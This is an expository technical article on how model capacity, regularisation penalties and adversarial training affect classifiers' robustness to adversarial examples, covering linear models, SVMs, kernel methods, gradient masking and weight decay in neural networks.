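# How classifier capacity and regularisation affect vulnerability to adversarial examples

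## Adversarial examples, capacity and regularisation: the basic ideas

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as an image or an email, one of a fixed set of labels. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the classifier mislabel it. Researchers first studied the problem in spam filtering. It became famous in 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small to notice could make the best image-recognition networks of the day misclassify images.

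Adversarial examples also fool classifiers other than neural networks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attacked a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary images to 99% when they shifted each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, a change that leaves the digits easily readable to a person.

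How far an input must move before its label changes depends partly on the designer's choices of capacity and regularisation. Capacity is how complicated a function the model can fit. Regularisation is any penalty or constraint during training that favours simpler functions. Less capacity and more regularisation sometimes make a classifier more robust, because complicated functions can have wiggly boundaries that pass close to the data. But a function that keeps the correct label throughout a neighbourhood of every data point may itself have to be complicated. The word "capacity" also covers at least three different quantities.

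### The attacker's budget

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) counts x + δ, the original input x plus a change δ, as an adversarial example if the model misclassifies it and the size of δ is at most ε, the perturbation budget.

The size of an adversarial change is measured with a norm. The l2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an l-infinity budget of ε lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε. The same ε therefore allows much larger changes under the l-infinity norm than under the l2 norm. On a 28-by-28 greyscale image with pixel values from 0 to 1, an l-infinity budget of 8/255, or about 0.03 (eight brightness steps in an 8-bit image), permits a change with an l2 norm of up to about 0.88.

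Robust accuracy is measured as the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried within the budget. Computing the true worst case is usually intractable, so the measured value is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a stronger attack can only lower that bound.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model and all its parameters, and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and tries them on the target, which often works even when the two models have different architectures and training sets. Robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box ones, as Carlini and colleagues note, but the reverse is not true.

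### Distance to the decision boundary

A two-class classifier can use a score f(x) that is positive for one class and negative for the other. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where f(x) = 0. For a linear classifier, f(x) = w·x + b, and the smallest change to x that reaches the boundary has an exact formula.

The change must satisfy w·δ = −f(x). Hölder's inequality limits what a change of a given size can do: |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖∗ ‖δ‖. Here ‖w‖∗ is the dual norm, the largest value of w·u over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1. So no change smaller than |f(x)|/‖w‖∗ can reach the boundary, and a change that points along the maximising u, or directly against it, gets there at exactly that size:

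distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖∗

The l2 norm is its own dual, and the best l2 attack moves the input along w. The dual of the l-infinity norm is the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The best l-infinity attack changes every coordinate by the same amount, in a direction determined by the sign of that coordinate's weight.

Suppose a linear classifier gives a 784-pixel image a score of 1, and every weight is +0.01 or −0.01. The weight vector has an l2 norm of 0.28 and an l1 norm of 7.84, so the boundary is 3.57 away in l2 but only 0.128 away in l-infinity. If the number of pixels quadruples while the score and the weight size stay the same, the l-infinity distance drops to 0.032. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the vulnerability of plain linear models to this effect, in which many tiny changes add up to a large change in the score because they all push it the same way.

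A nonlinear score has no such formula. Near x, though, it resembles its tangent plane, so the input gradient can stand in for w:

first-order estimate = |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖∗

*Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) derives this estimate and builds a training loss from it. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) had already used the same idea in an attack that steps to where the tangent plane crosses zero, recomputes the gradient there, and repeats until the label changes. With more than two classes, f becomes the gap between the predicted class's score and another class's score, and the distance is the smallest over all the other classes.

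The estimated distance to the boundary can be too small or too large. In the networks that *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) examined, it was well below the true distance except for points within 0.01 of the boundary. Overestimates are more dangerous, and they can occur even in one dimension. For example, if f(x) = 1 − x² and the starting point is x = 0.1, the score is 0.99 and the slope is −0.2, so the estimate is 4.95. The boundary is at x = 1, only 0.9 away. The estimate is too large because the slope is small at the starting point and gets steeper towards the boundary.

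A guarantee has to allow for that growth. If L is the Lipschitz constant of f, the largest rate at which its output can change per unit change of input, then a change δ moves the score by at most L‖δ‖. The label cannot flip while ‖δ‖ is below

guaranteed distance = |f(x)| / L

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, prove a local version, in which L need only hold inside a ball of radius R around x and the guarantee extends only to distance R. In the example above, the slope of 1 − x² grows without limit, so the global L is infinite and the global guarantee is zero. The local guarantee, with the best choice of R, is about 0.66, compared with a true distance of 0.9. For neural networks with one hidden layer, their local bounds on the constant were up to eight times smaller than global ones. They point out that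 a good robust classifier is nearly flat over large regions with sharp steps between them, and a global constant reflects only the steps.

Multiplying f by a positive constant, such as 1,000 or 0.001, changes no decisions, because only the sign of f matters. The score, the gradient and the Lipschitz constant all scale by the same factor, which cancels in all three formulas. A small gradient or Lipschitz constant therefore doesn't show that a classifier is robust unless it is small relative to the score. This matters for regularisation, because a penalty that shrinks the gradient often shrinks the score too.

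### Support vector machines, kernels and penalties

A support vector machine (SVM) with labels yᵢ of +1 or −1 chooses w and b to minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

The second term is the hinge loss, which is zero once a training point is on the correct side with a score of at least 1. A point with a score of exactly 1 lies 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, so keeping w short keeps the boundary away from the data. C sets how heavily violations of that margin are penalised, so a small C means strong regularisation.

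Kernel methods extend this to curved boundaries by writing the score as a weighted sum over the training points:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

The kernel k measures how similar two inputs are. If r is the l2 distance between them, the Gaussian kernel is exp(−γr²), where γ = 1/(2σ²), and the Laplacian kernel is exp(−r/σ). In both, the kernel width σ is the distance over which a training point influences predictions, so a large γ means a narrow kernel. The Laplacian kernel has a sharp peak at r = 0 and a longer tail than the Gaussian, which is smooth everywhere.

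Each kernel defines a norm that measures the size of a function, called the function norm or RKHS norm, with ‖f‖² = Σᵢⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). Kernel ridge regression minimises the squared error on the training labels plus a ridge penalty, λ‖f‖². The coefficients α solve the linear system (K + λI)α = y, where K holds the kernel values between all pairs of training points. When K is invertible, setting λ to zero makes the function interpolate, meaning that it fits every training label exactly, including any wrong ones. Kernel SVMs penalise the same norm but use the hinge loss.

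Weight decay regularises a neural network by adding a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the training loss. For a linear model, this is the same as the ridge penalty. In a deep network, weight decay acts on the parameters, and its effect on the function the network computes is less direct.

### Three meanings of capacity

"High capacity" can mean that a model has many parameters, that its function norm is large (or the penalty on the norm is weak), or that its kernel is narrow enough to fit labels that change over short distances. These properties often don't change together.

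A kernel classifier trained on n points has n coefficients per class, whatever its kernel width or ridge penalty λ. Raising λ shrinks the function norm without changing the number of parameters. In a neural network, duplicating a hidden unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies adds parameters but lowers the penalty on the sum of squared outgoing weights, and the network still computes the same function.

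Kernel width and norm can give opposite rankings of capacity. For example, when a Gaussian kernel is used to exactly fit two training points one unit apart, labelled +1 and −1, the smallest possible squared norm is 2/(1 − k), where k is the kernel value between the two points. For a narrow kernel with σ = 0.5, k is 0.135 and the squared norm is 2.3. For a wide one with σ = 2, k is 0.88 and the squared norm is 17. The narrow kernel, which most people would call the high-capacity setting, produces the smaller norm. Changing σ changes both the function and the definition of the norm, so norms from kernels of different widths are not comparable.

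Researchers testing the effect of "capacity" therefore have to specify which setting they varied. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) separately varied the width, the ridge penalty and, in models that approximate a kernel with a finite set of random features, the number of features. These changes affected robust accuracy differently.

### Adversarial training

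Capacity and regularisation shape robustness indirectly. Adversarial training goes at it directly, by training on inputs perturbed to raise the loss and recomputing those perturbations as the model changes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a min-max problem over the parameters θ:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

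The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so attacks approximate it. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, adding ε times the sign of the loss gradient to the input. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, projecting the input back onto the allowed set whenever a step leaves it.

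Goodfellow and colleagues used the one-step method on a network that classified handwritten digits. Adversarial training cut its error rate on one-step adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of plus or minus ε on each pixel left the error at 86.2%. Random noise mostly cancels out in the sum w·δ, so it rarely moves the input in the direction an attacker would pick.

The 17.9% figure is somewhat suspect, however, because it comes from the same kind of attack that the network trained on. Carlini and colleagues warn that a model can overfit to the attack used in training without becoming robust to others.

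### Gradient masking

That can happen through gradient masking, where uninformative gradients make an attack fail even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Rounding is the simplest case, and *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes it for heavily quantised networks, which store numbers at low precision. The derivative of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere, so it doesn't show a gradient attack how to change the input. An attacker can instead compute the perturbation on a smooth, full-precision copy and transfer it to the quantised network.

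Masking can also come from the scale of the scores alone. The cross-entropy loss, the usual objective for both training and attack, depends on the probability that the model gives the correct class. If the correct class leads its only rival by 6 in score, the rival's probability is about 0.0025, and the loss still has a usable gradient. Multiplying the scores by 20 leaves the decision boundary unchanged but increases the lead to 120. The rival's probability is then about 10⁻⁵², which a computer working in single precision stores as zero, so the gradient is also zero.

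Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated this on a published image classifier. Nearly every entry of its loss gradient was zero, and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the classifier's scores by a constant does not change its decisions, but it allowed the same attack to produce a much lower and more accurate estimate of robust accuracy.

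Mistakes of this kind have been common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference that all claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

A weak attack can make any setting look safe. For example, an attack that returns its input unchanged gives every model a robust accuracy equal to its ordinary accuracy. Comparisons across capacity settings are especially prone to this error, because width and regularisation both change the gradients that the attack depends on. If robust accuracy rises across these settings, the decision boundary may have moved away from the data, or the attack may have become less effective.

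The standard check for gradient masking compares gradient attacks with gradient-free ones. SPSA, a common gradient-free method, shifts all the coordinates up or down at random, compares the loss there with the loss after the opposite shift, and averages many such comparisons to estimate the gradient roughly. It uses less information than a white-box attack, so it should do worse. When it does better, Carlini and colleagues treat that as strong evidence of masking. Yadav and colleagues found the expected order when they tested a Laplacian-kernel SVM on small images of clothing with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy was 69% under PGD, a white-box attack, and 83% under SPSA. Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs, including one-step attacks that beat iterative ones and attacks that never reach 100% success however large the budget.

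Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) built a counterexample that shows none of the listed signs, even though its apparent robustness comes from masked gradients. SPSA also has a limitation. If the loss is flat because the scores are huge, comparing the losses at two nearby points reveals no more than the gradient does. Attacks that use only the predicted label avoid that problem but need many more queries. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree, which seems right because a model's gradients can be somewhat misleading without being useless.

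Many researchers now run AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's fixed set of four attacks, one of which (Square Attack) uses no gradients. It cut the robust accuracy of 13 published models by more than 10%. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes it as a popular benchmark, but Croce and Hein call it a minimal test. A study of capacity has to run it at every setting, because gradient masking can appear at only one end of the range, as it does with very narrow Gaussian kernels.

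## How regularisation protects a linear classifier

Shrinking a linear classifier's weights w and bias b by the same factor leaves its boundary where it was. A penalty on the size of w can move the boundary only because training balances the penalty against the loss, which falls as the scores of correctly classified points grow. For support vector machines, the penalty exactly equals the extra loss that an attacker could cause by changing the training inputs up to a certain limit.

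### A penalty that equals a worst-case loss

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, start from an SVM with no penalty at all and let an adversary move the training points. All the points share a single budget c, so the adversary can spread it thinly or use all of it on one point. Training against this adversary means choosing w and b to minimise

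max over Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c of Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ + δᵢ) + b))

Suppose that the data are non-separable, meaning that no linear classifier gets every training point right. Xu and colleagues prove that, for every w and b, the worst-case loss then equals

c‖w‖∗ + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

which is the ordinary hinge loss plus c times the dual norm of w.

The proof first bounds how much the perturbations can increase the total loss. By Hölder's inequality, moving point i by δᵢ lowers yᵢf(xᵢ) by at most ‖w‖∗‖δᵢ‖. The hinge loss at each point rises by no more than yᵢf(xᵢ) falls, so the total loss rises by at most ‖w‖∗ Σᵢ‖δᵢ‖, which is at most c‖w‖∗.

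The last step is to find an attack that does this much damage. Because the data are non-separable, every choice of w and b leaves at least one training point on the wrong side. That point's hinge loss is already on its sloping part, where each unit drop in score adds one unit of loss. An adversary who uses the whole budget on that point, in the worst direction, therefore raises the loss by exactly c‖w‖∗.

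This last step can fail when the data are separable. Suppose some linear classifier puts every training point on the correct side of its boundary and more than c away from it. Multiplying its w and b by a large enough number raises every score above 1 even after the attack, so the worst-case loss is zero. The penalised loss can't reach zero, because c‖w‖∗ is positive unless w is zero, and a classifier with w = 0 can't separate the classes.

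An ordinary SVM penalises ½‖w‖² instead of c‖w‖. For l2 attacks, the two penalties give the same solutions when their strengths match. Comparing the optimality conditions of the two problems gives c = ‖w‖/C, where w is the trained weight vector. For example, if C is 1, ‖w‖ is 2 and there are 1,000 training points, the SVM has minimised its loss against a hidden total budget of 2, or 0.002 per point if spread evenly.

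An experiment in *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* (2026) agrees with the theory. The researchers removed the penalty from an SVM and trained it to withstand uncertainty in the training data. Increasing that uncertainty changed test accuracy in much the same way as lowering C did in an ordinary SVM. They measured accuracy on unattacked test points, so the experiment supports the equivalence but does not show how either SVM would perform under attack.

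### A shared budget and a separate budget for each point

Someone attacking a finished classifier has no reason to share a budget between inputs. A spammer who sends a thousand emails can disguise every one of them. The matching training problem gives each point its own budget ε, and the worst-case loss becomes

Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ) + ε‖w‖∗)

The dual norm is now inside the hinge, so it affects only those points whose score after the attack is below 1.

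Take a classifier with ‖w‖∗ = 1 and three training points whose values of yᵢf(xᵢ) are −0.5, 0.8 and 3. Their hinge losses are 1.5, 0.2 and 0, a total of 1.7. An adversary with a shared budget of 0.3 can raise the total to 2.0. With a separate budget of 0.3 for each point, it can raise the losses of the first two points by 0.3 each, for a total of 2.3. The third point's value falls from 3 to 2.7, so its loss stays at 0.

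If all m training points had low scores, giving each its own budget of c would add mc‖w‖∗ to the loss, m times as much as a shared budget of c. Xu and colleagues consider that far too conservative. They mainly want to explain why regularised SVMs do well on new data, and they treat the test set as a copy of the training set disturbed by noise. Noise is unlikely to push every point in its worst direction at once, but an attacker can. Separate budgets are therefore the better model for adversarial examples, although they are only approximately equivalent to an ordinary penalty.

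### L1 weight decay and adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues worked out the difference for logistic regression under an l-infinity attack. The fast gradient sign method finds the true worst case for a linear model, so adversarial training has an exact formula. With ζ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ), it minimises the average over the training points of

ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))

In their paper, the label y also multiplies the ε term, which is correct only for the class labelled +1. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) gives the general form used here.

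L1 weight decay instead minimises the average of ζ(−y(w·x + b)) plus λ‖w‖₁. Both formulas contain ‖w‖₁, but adversarial training puts it inside the loss, where its effect can fade. If m = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁ is a training point's score after the attack, the point's pressure to shrink ‖w‖₁ is ε/(1 + eᵐ). This is half of ε at m = 0, 0.7% of ε at m = 5 and less than 0.005% of ε at m = 10, so a point that stays correctly classified by a wide margin under attack has almost no influence on the weights.

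L1 weight decay penalises the weights with the same strength λ however good the margins are, whereas the penalty from adversarial training can fade as the margins improve. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore describe L1 decay as more "worst case" than adversarial training. They add that this fading isn't guaranteed. If the model cannot fit the data well, its scores stay low and adversarial training makes the underfitting worse.

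*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* supports this reading from another direction.

The 2018 paper gives upper and lower bounds on the adversarial loss of a linear classifier and concludes that adversarial training acts essentially as a penalty on the dual norm. Because the slope of ζ lies between 0 and 1, the adversarial loss is at least the ordinary loss and at most the ordinary loss plus ε‖w‖∗. It is close to the upper bound when the attack succeeds on most training points, and close to the lower bound when the attack succeeds on very few.

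With more than two classes, L1 decay overestimates the damage an attacker can do even more. It treats each class's score as if the attacker could perturb it independently, but a single change to the input rarely aligns with every class's weight vector. In neural networks, Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but even an L1 coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer was too strong and left the training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients allowed normal training but brought no benefit.

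In the logistic formula, the effective L1 coefficient is ε times the probability that the model gives to the wrong label after the attack. When that probability averages 1%, an ε of 0.25 penalises ‖w‖₁ as strongly as an L1 coefficient of 0.0025, which may explain the hundredfold gap between the two numbers.

### Matching the penalty to the attack

The dual norm in these formulas depends on how the attacker's budget is defined, so no single penalty suits every attack. Demontis, Russu and colleagues worked out the consequences for spam and malware filters in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017).

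| Norm that limits the attacker | Typical attack | Matching penalty | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | Small changes to many features | l2, as in an ordinary SVM | Shrinks them all, few exactly zero |
| l-infinity | The same small change to every feature | l1 | Sets many to zero |
| l1 | Large changes to a few features | l-infinity | Caps the largest, so they become more even |

The l1 case fits spam well, because a spammer wants to change as few words as possible. Suppose each feature records whether a word is present, and an email has a spam score of 3. If one absent word has a weight of −3, adding it brings the email to the boundary. If no weight is larger than 0.1 in magnitude, the spammer has to add or remove at least 30 words.

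Demontis and colleagues tested SVMs with different penalties on spam, using the 200 most informative words, and on malicious PDF files, using counts of 114 keywords. The attacker knew the classifier and changed a growing number of features. On both tasks, the SVM with the l-infinity penalty lost performance most slowly, as the theory predicts. But it uses nearly all the features, which makes it slower to run. The researchers therefore also tried a weighted mixture of the l1 and l-infinity penalties, which gave reasonable security with far fewer non-zero weights.

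The training sets held only 500 examples each. The researchers chose each SVM's settings by a criterion that rewarded evenness and sparsity in the weights as well as accuracy, so the results don't completely isolate the penalty's effect. The theory also fits the PDF task imperfectly. Removing keywords can break a PDF file, so the attacker could only add them, but the theory's norm treats increases and decreases alike. On this task, the SVM with the mixed penalty was more secure than the ordinary SVM even though its weights were less even.

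The choice of penalty still matters when the classifier undergoes adversarial training. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, calculated the exact error of such classifiers in the limit where the numbers of training points and input dimensions grow together. Penalising the weights with the dual of the norm that measures the attack could improve both robustness and ordinary accuracy substantially more than other penalties. When data were scarce, the choice mattered more as the perturbations grew. The calculation assumes Gaussian inputs and labels from a linear rule, possibly with noise.

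*Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) reaches the same recommendation using bounds on how well robustness carries over from training data to new data. With a suitable penalty, those bounds don't grow with the number of input dimensions.

### Very weak regularisation on separable data

When the data are separable, many linear classifiers get every training point right, and the most robust of them is the one that withstands the largest attack on those points. In *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) identify it using an older result from robust optimisation. If w and b are scaled so that the smallest yᵢf(xᵢ) is 1, the nearest training point lies 1/‖w‖∗ from the boundary, so the most robust classifier is the one whose w has the smallest dual norm.

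A regularised classifier approaches this solution as the strength λ of its penalty goes to zero. When λ is tiny, the norm of w grows large and the loss comes almost entirely from the points nearest the boundary. Turning w towards the direction with the largest margin reduces that loss the most for a given norm, because that direction gives those points the highest score per unit of norm.

Faghri and colleagues confirmed this on synthetic data with more dimensions than training points. Training with a weak l1 penalty produced the classifier most robust to l-infinity attacks, and training with a weak l-infinity penalty produced the one most robust to l1 attacks. The gap in robustness between matched and mismatched penalties grew with the ratio of dimensions to training points. Adversarial training produced the most robust classifier only when the researchers set the perturbation size to the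 largest that any linear classifier could withstand, which nobody knows in advance.

The training algorithm alone can have the same effect as a regularisation penalty. On separable data, plain gradient descent converges to the direction most robust to l2 attacks. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, converges to the direction most robust to l-infinity attacks.

Feng and Paudice prove that if some linear classifier gets every training point right even under attack, gradient descent with adversarial training converges to a different weight direction from the one that ordinary training finds. This happens even though the pressure on the norm fades during training.

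One of their datasets has only two points, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), both labelled +1, so the results can be checked by hand. The classifier has no bias term b. Ordinary gradient descent converges to the direction (2, 1), whose boundary is 0.417 from the nearer point in the l-infinity norm. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.25 converges to (1, 0), which raises that distance to 0.5. The resulting classifier ignores the second coordinate because the attacker can reduce that coordinate to zero at the first point. However, convergence is extremely slow. The remaining error shrinks like ln(ln t)/ln t after t steps, and this ratio is still about 0.19 after a million steps.

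### Boundary tilting

The theorem shows that, on separable data, very weak regularisation gives the most robust of the classifiers that get every training point right. Strong regularisation can still be worth recommending because a classifier may do better to ignore some of those points.

Suppose a point at (1, 0) is labelled +1 and a point at (−1, 0) is labelled −1. The maximum-margin boundary is the vertical line halfway between them, at a distance of 1 from each. Adding a mislabelled point at (1, 0.1) with the label −1 leaves the data separable, but the boundary now has to pass between (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). The maximum-margin boundary tilts by 87 degrees and lies only 0.05 from all three points. No linear classifier that fits all three labels can have a larger distance to its nearest point. A classifier that does not fit the mislabelled point can stay at a distance of 1 from the other two.

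Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argue that this kind of tilt is the main source of strong adversarial examples in linear classifiers. They measure tilt as the angle between w and the weight vector of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each input to the class with the closer mean. That weight vector is the difference between the two class means. The larger the angle, the closer the boundary lies to the class means.

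They offer this as an alternative to Goodfellow and colleagues' account, in which many tiny changes add up in high dimensions. In that account, the score stays fixed as the number of pixels grows, but Tanay and Griffin object that the score normally grows too. They enlarged images of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear SVM on each version. The l2 change needed to fool the SVM on 99% of test digits rose from 4.6 to 31, but that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. Their objection is convincing for image resolution, where the extra pixels repeat the same signal. It is weaker when extra features give the attacker more to change without helping to separate the classes.

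A boundary can tilt a long way without any visible loss of accuracy if the data vary very little in the direction of the tilt. Suppose that the class means lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and that each class has a standard deviation of 0.1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. With w along the first axis, each mean is 1 from the boundary, or 10 standard deviations. Tilting w by 80 degrees changes both figures:

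distance = cos 80° = 0.17

standard deviation along w = √(0.1² cos² 80° + 0.01² sin² 80°) = 0.020

The boundary is now almost six times closer to the means, but the means are still 8.7 standard deviations from it. Both classifiers would make practically no errors on ordinary test data. An attacker can reach the tilted boundary from (1, 0) by moving the input 0.03 along the first axis and 0.17 along the second. The second shift is 17 standard deviations, so the adversarial example lies in a region that ordinary data never reach, and testing on ordinary data would not reveal the vulnerability.

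Tilting the boundary too far reduces accuracy. At 89 degrees, the means are only 1.7 standard deviations from the boundary, and about 4% of inputs fall on the wrong side. But if the standard deviation along the second axis were 0.001, the means at 89 degrees would again be 8.7 standard deviations from the boundary, at a distance of only 0.017. The less the data vary in some direction, the more vulnerable a classifier can become without losing accuracy.

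### Tilting and the strength of regularisation

Tanay and Griffin first tested regularisation on artificial images whose left half was noise and whose right half was black for one class and white for the other. They replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, so that no classifier could have an error rate below 2.5% on new data. A regularised SVM tilted by only 3 degrees and had a training error of 2.2%. An unregularised SVM fitted every training image, including the pure noise, and tilted by 87 degrees. This tilt reduced the boundary's average distance from the data to about 5% of the maximum possible.

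They then trained SVMs on the handwritten 3s and 7s with seven values of C, from 0.00001 to 10. Under the strongest regularisation (C = 0.00001), w was 4 degrees from the nearest-centroid direction. Under the weakest (C = 10), it was 83 degrees away, which cuts the average distance to the boundary to about an eighth. The growing tilt made the classifier more accurate on new digits until C reached 0.01, where test error was lowest. At higher values, training error approached zero while test error rose, and the weights came to look like random noise as w turned towards directions in which the images barely vary.

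The convergence to the nearest-centroid classifier follows from the SVM formula. When C is very small, w is so short that every training point has a score below 1 in size, and every point is on the sloping part of the hinge. The loss is then a straight-line function of w. If the two classes are equally large, setting the derivative to zero gives

w = C Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

which points from one class mean to the other. Tanay later explained the same effect geometrically in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*. Strong regularisation maximises the average distance from the training points to the boundary, counting misclassified points as negative. For two equally large classes, that average is half the distance between the class means times the cosine of the tilt, so it is greatest when there is no tilt at all.

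That essay extends the experiment to every pair of digits, with 81 strengths of regularisation for each pair. Training error was lowest when regularisation was weak, the average distance was greatest when it was strong, and test error was again lowest at intermediate strengths. The harm from weak regularisation depended on the digits. A classifier tends to tilt more for pairs that are hard to separate, such as 7s and 9s, than for easy pairs such as 0s and 1s.

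Strong regularisation reduces ordinary test accuracy, because the nearest-centroid classifier ignores any information beyond the class means. On the 3s and 7s, one of Tanay and Griffin's more strongly regularised SVMs misclassified 2.7% of test digits, and they note that weaker regularisation does better. Neither study reports robust accuracy at a fixed budget, so they don't show which C is best against a given attacker. The best C must be close to the value that minimises ordinary test error when the budget is tiny, and it is probably smaller for larger budgets. The measured distances are reliable, because they come from an exact formula rather than an attack that could fail through gradient masking.

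The protection also depends on applying the penalty in the space where the attacker makes changes. Tanay and Griffin trained SVMs on the same digits after whitening, a standard preprocessing step that rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction. They chose C for the best performance, and test error was 1.5%. In the original pixel space, however, w was at a right angle to the nearest-centroid direction, and changes of around 10⁻¹⁸ could alter the label.

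Duality explains why. If whitening turns an image x into Ax, an l2 penalty on the new weights protects against changes δ for which ‖Aδ‖ is small, rather than those for which ‖δ‖ is small. Where A stretches a direction a millionfold, a change that is invisible in the image can be large after whitening, and the penalty then gives little protection against it.

### What carries over to kernels

A kernel classifier's score is also linear, but in a feature vector Φ(x) rather than in the input x. The kernel defines Φ implicitly, with k(x, x′) equal to the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(x′), and Φ(x) may have infinitely many coordinates. The function norm ‖f‖ is the length of the weight vector in this feature space. Xu and colleagues show that their proof still works here, so if the feature vectors are non-separable, the hinge loss plus c‖f‖ equals the worst-case hinge loss against an adversary who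 moves the feature vectors with a shared budget c.

Real attackers change x, and can move Φ(x) only to places that correspond to some input. For a Gaussian kernel, an input change of l2 length r moves the feature vector by

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖ = √(2 − 2 exp(−γr²))

which is roughly r/σ for small r, so the input-space protection depends on the kernel width. A classifier that withstands every feature-space move of a given size also withstands every input change that produces a move no larger than that. It is an excessive requirement, though. Every Gaussian feature vector has length 1, and most moves in feature space lead to points that no input can produce. There is a further complication, because a Gaussian kernel makes any set of distinct training points separable. The penalised loss is then only an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

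Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, turned this relaxation into a training method for regression, where the model predicts a number y instead of a class. Finding the worst input change for a kernel model is generally intractable, but the worst feature-space change has a simple formula. If each point has its own feature-space budget η, the worst-case squared error is

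(|y − f(x)| + η‖f‖)²

Expanding the square gives the ordinary squared error, a ridge penalty η²‖f‖², and a cross term 2η|y − f(x)|‖f‖ that is larger for points the model fits badly. The cross term shrinks as the fit improves, but the ridge penalty remains. Logistic regression behaves differently because its loss, unlike squared error, flattens out once a point is correctly classified by a wide margin.

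Ribeiro and colleagues proved that this quantity is always at least as large as the worst-case error over the corresponding input changes. They then attacked the inputs of several models trained on Abalone, a standard dataset for predicting the age of shellfish. The table shows R², where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always predicting the average.

| Training method | No attack | l2 attack, budget 0.1 | l-infinity attack, budget 0.1 |
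|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature-space adversarial training, η = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature-space adversarial training, η = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input-space adversarial training, l2 | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| Input-space adversarial training, l-infinity | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

The small feature-space budget improved robustness and barely reduced performance on clean data. The larger budget gave the most robustness to the l-infinity attack but reduced the model's R² on clean data by a third. Training on input changes, which the attacker uses, helped surprisingly little. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the feature-space problem is easier to optimise, so the weak result may reflect poor training more than a flaw in the objective.

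In the comparison with ridge regression, Ribeiro and colleagues chose the ridge penalty by cross-validation, which favours accuracy on clean data. A stronger penalty might have closed some of the gap. Regression has no decision boundary, so these figures measure how far an attack can shift a prediction, not how often it would change a label.

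## Weight decay in neural networks

The equality between a penalty and a worst-case loss has no simple counterpart for weight decay in a deep network. Weight decay can still reduce the input gradients, but experimental results differ on how much this improves robustness.

### Smaller weights and smaller gradients

Take a network with l layers of weights, W₁ to W_l, and ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Close to a given input, each unit is either on or off, so the network is linear there. Its input gradient is the product of the weight matrices, with zeros in the rows of the units that are off. Those zeros can't increase a matrix's norm, so

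‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_l‖

where ‖W_k‖ is the most that layer k can stretch a vector, measured in l2 length. In a four-layer network, shrinking every layer by 10% lowers this bound by 34%, because 0.9⁴ = 0.656.

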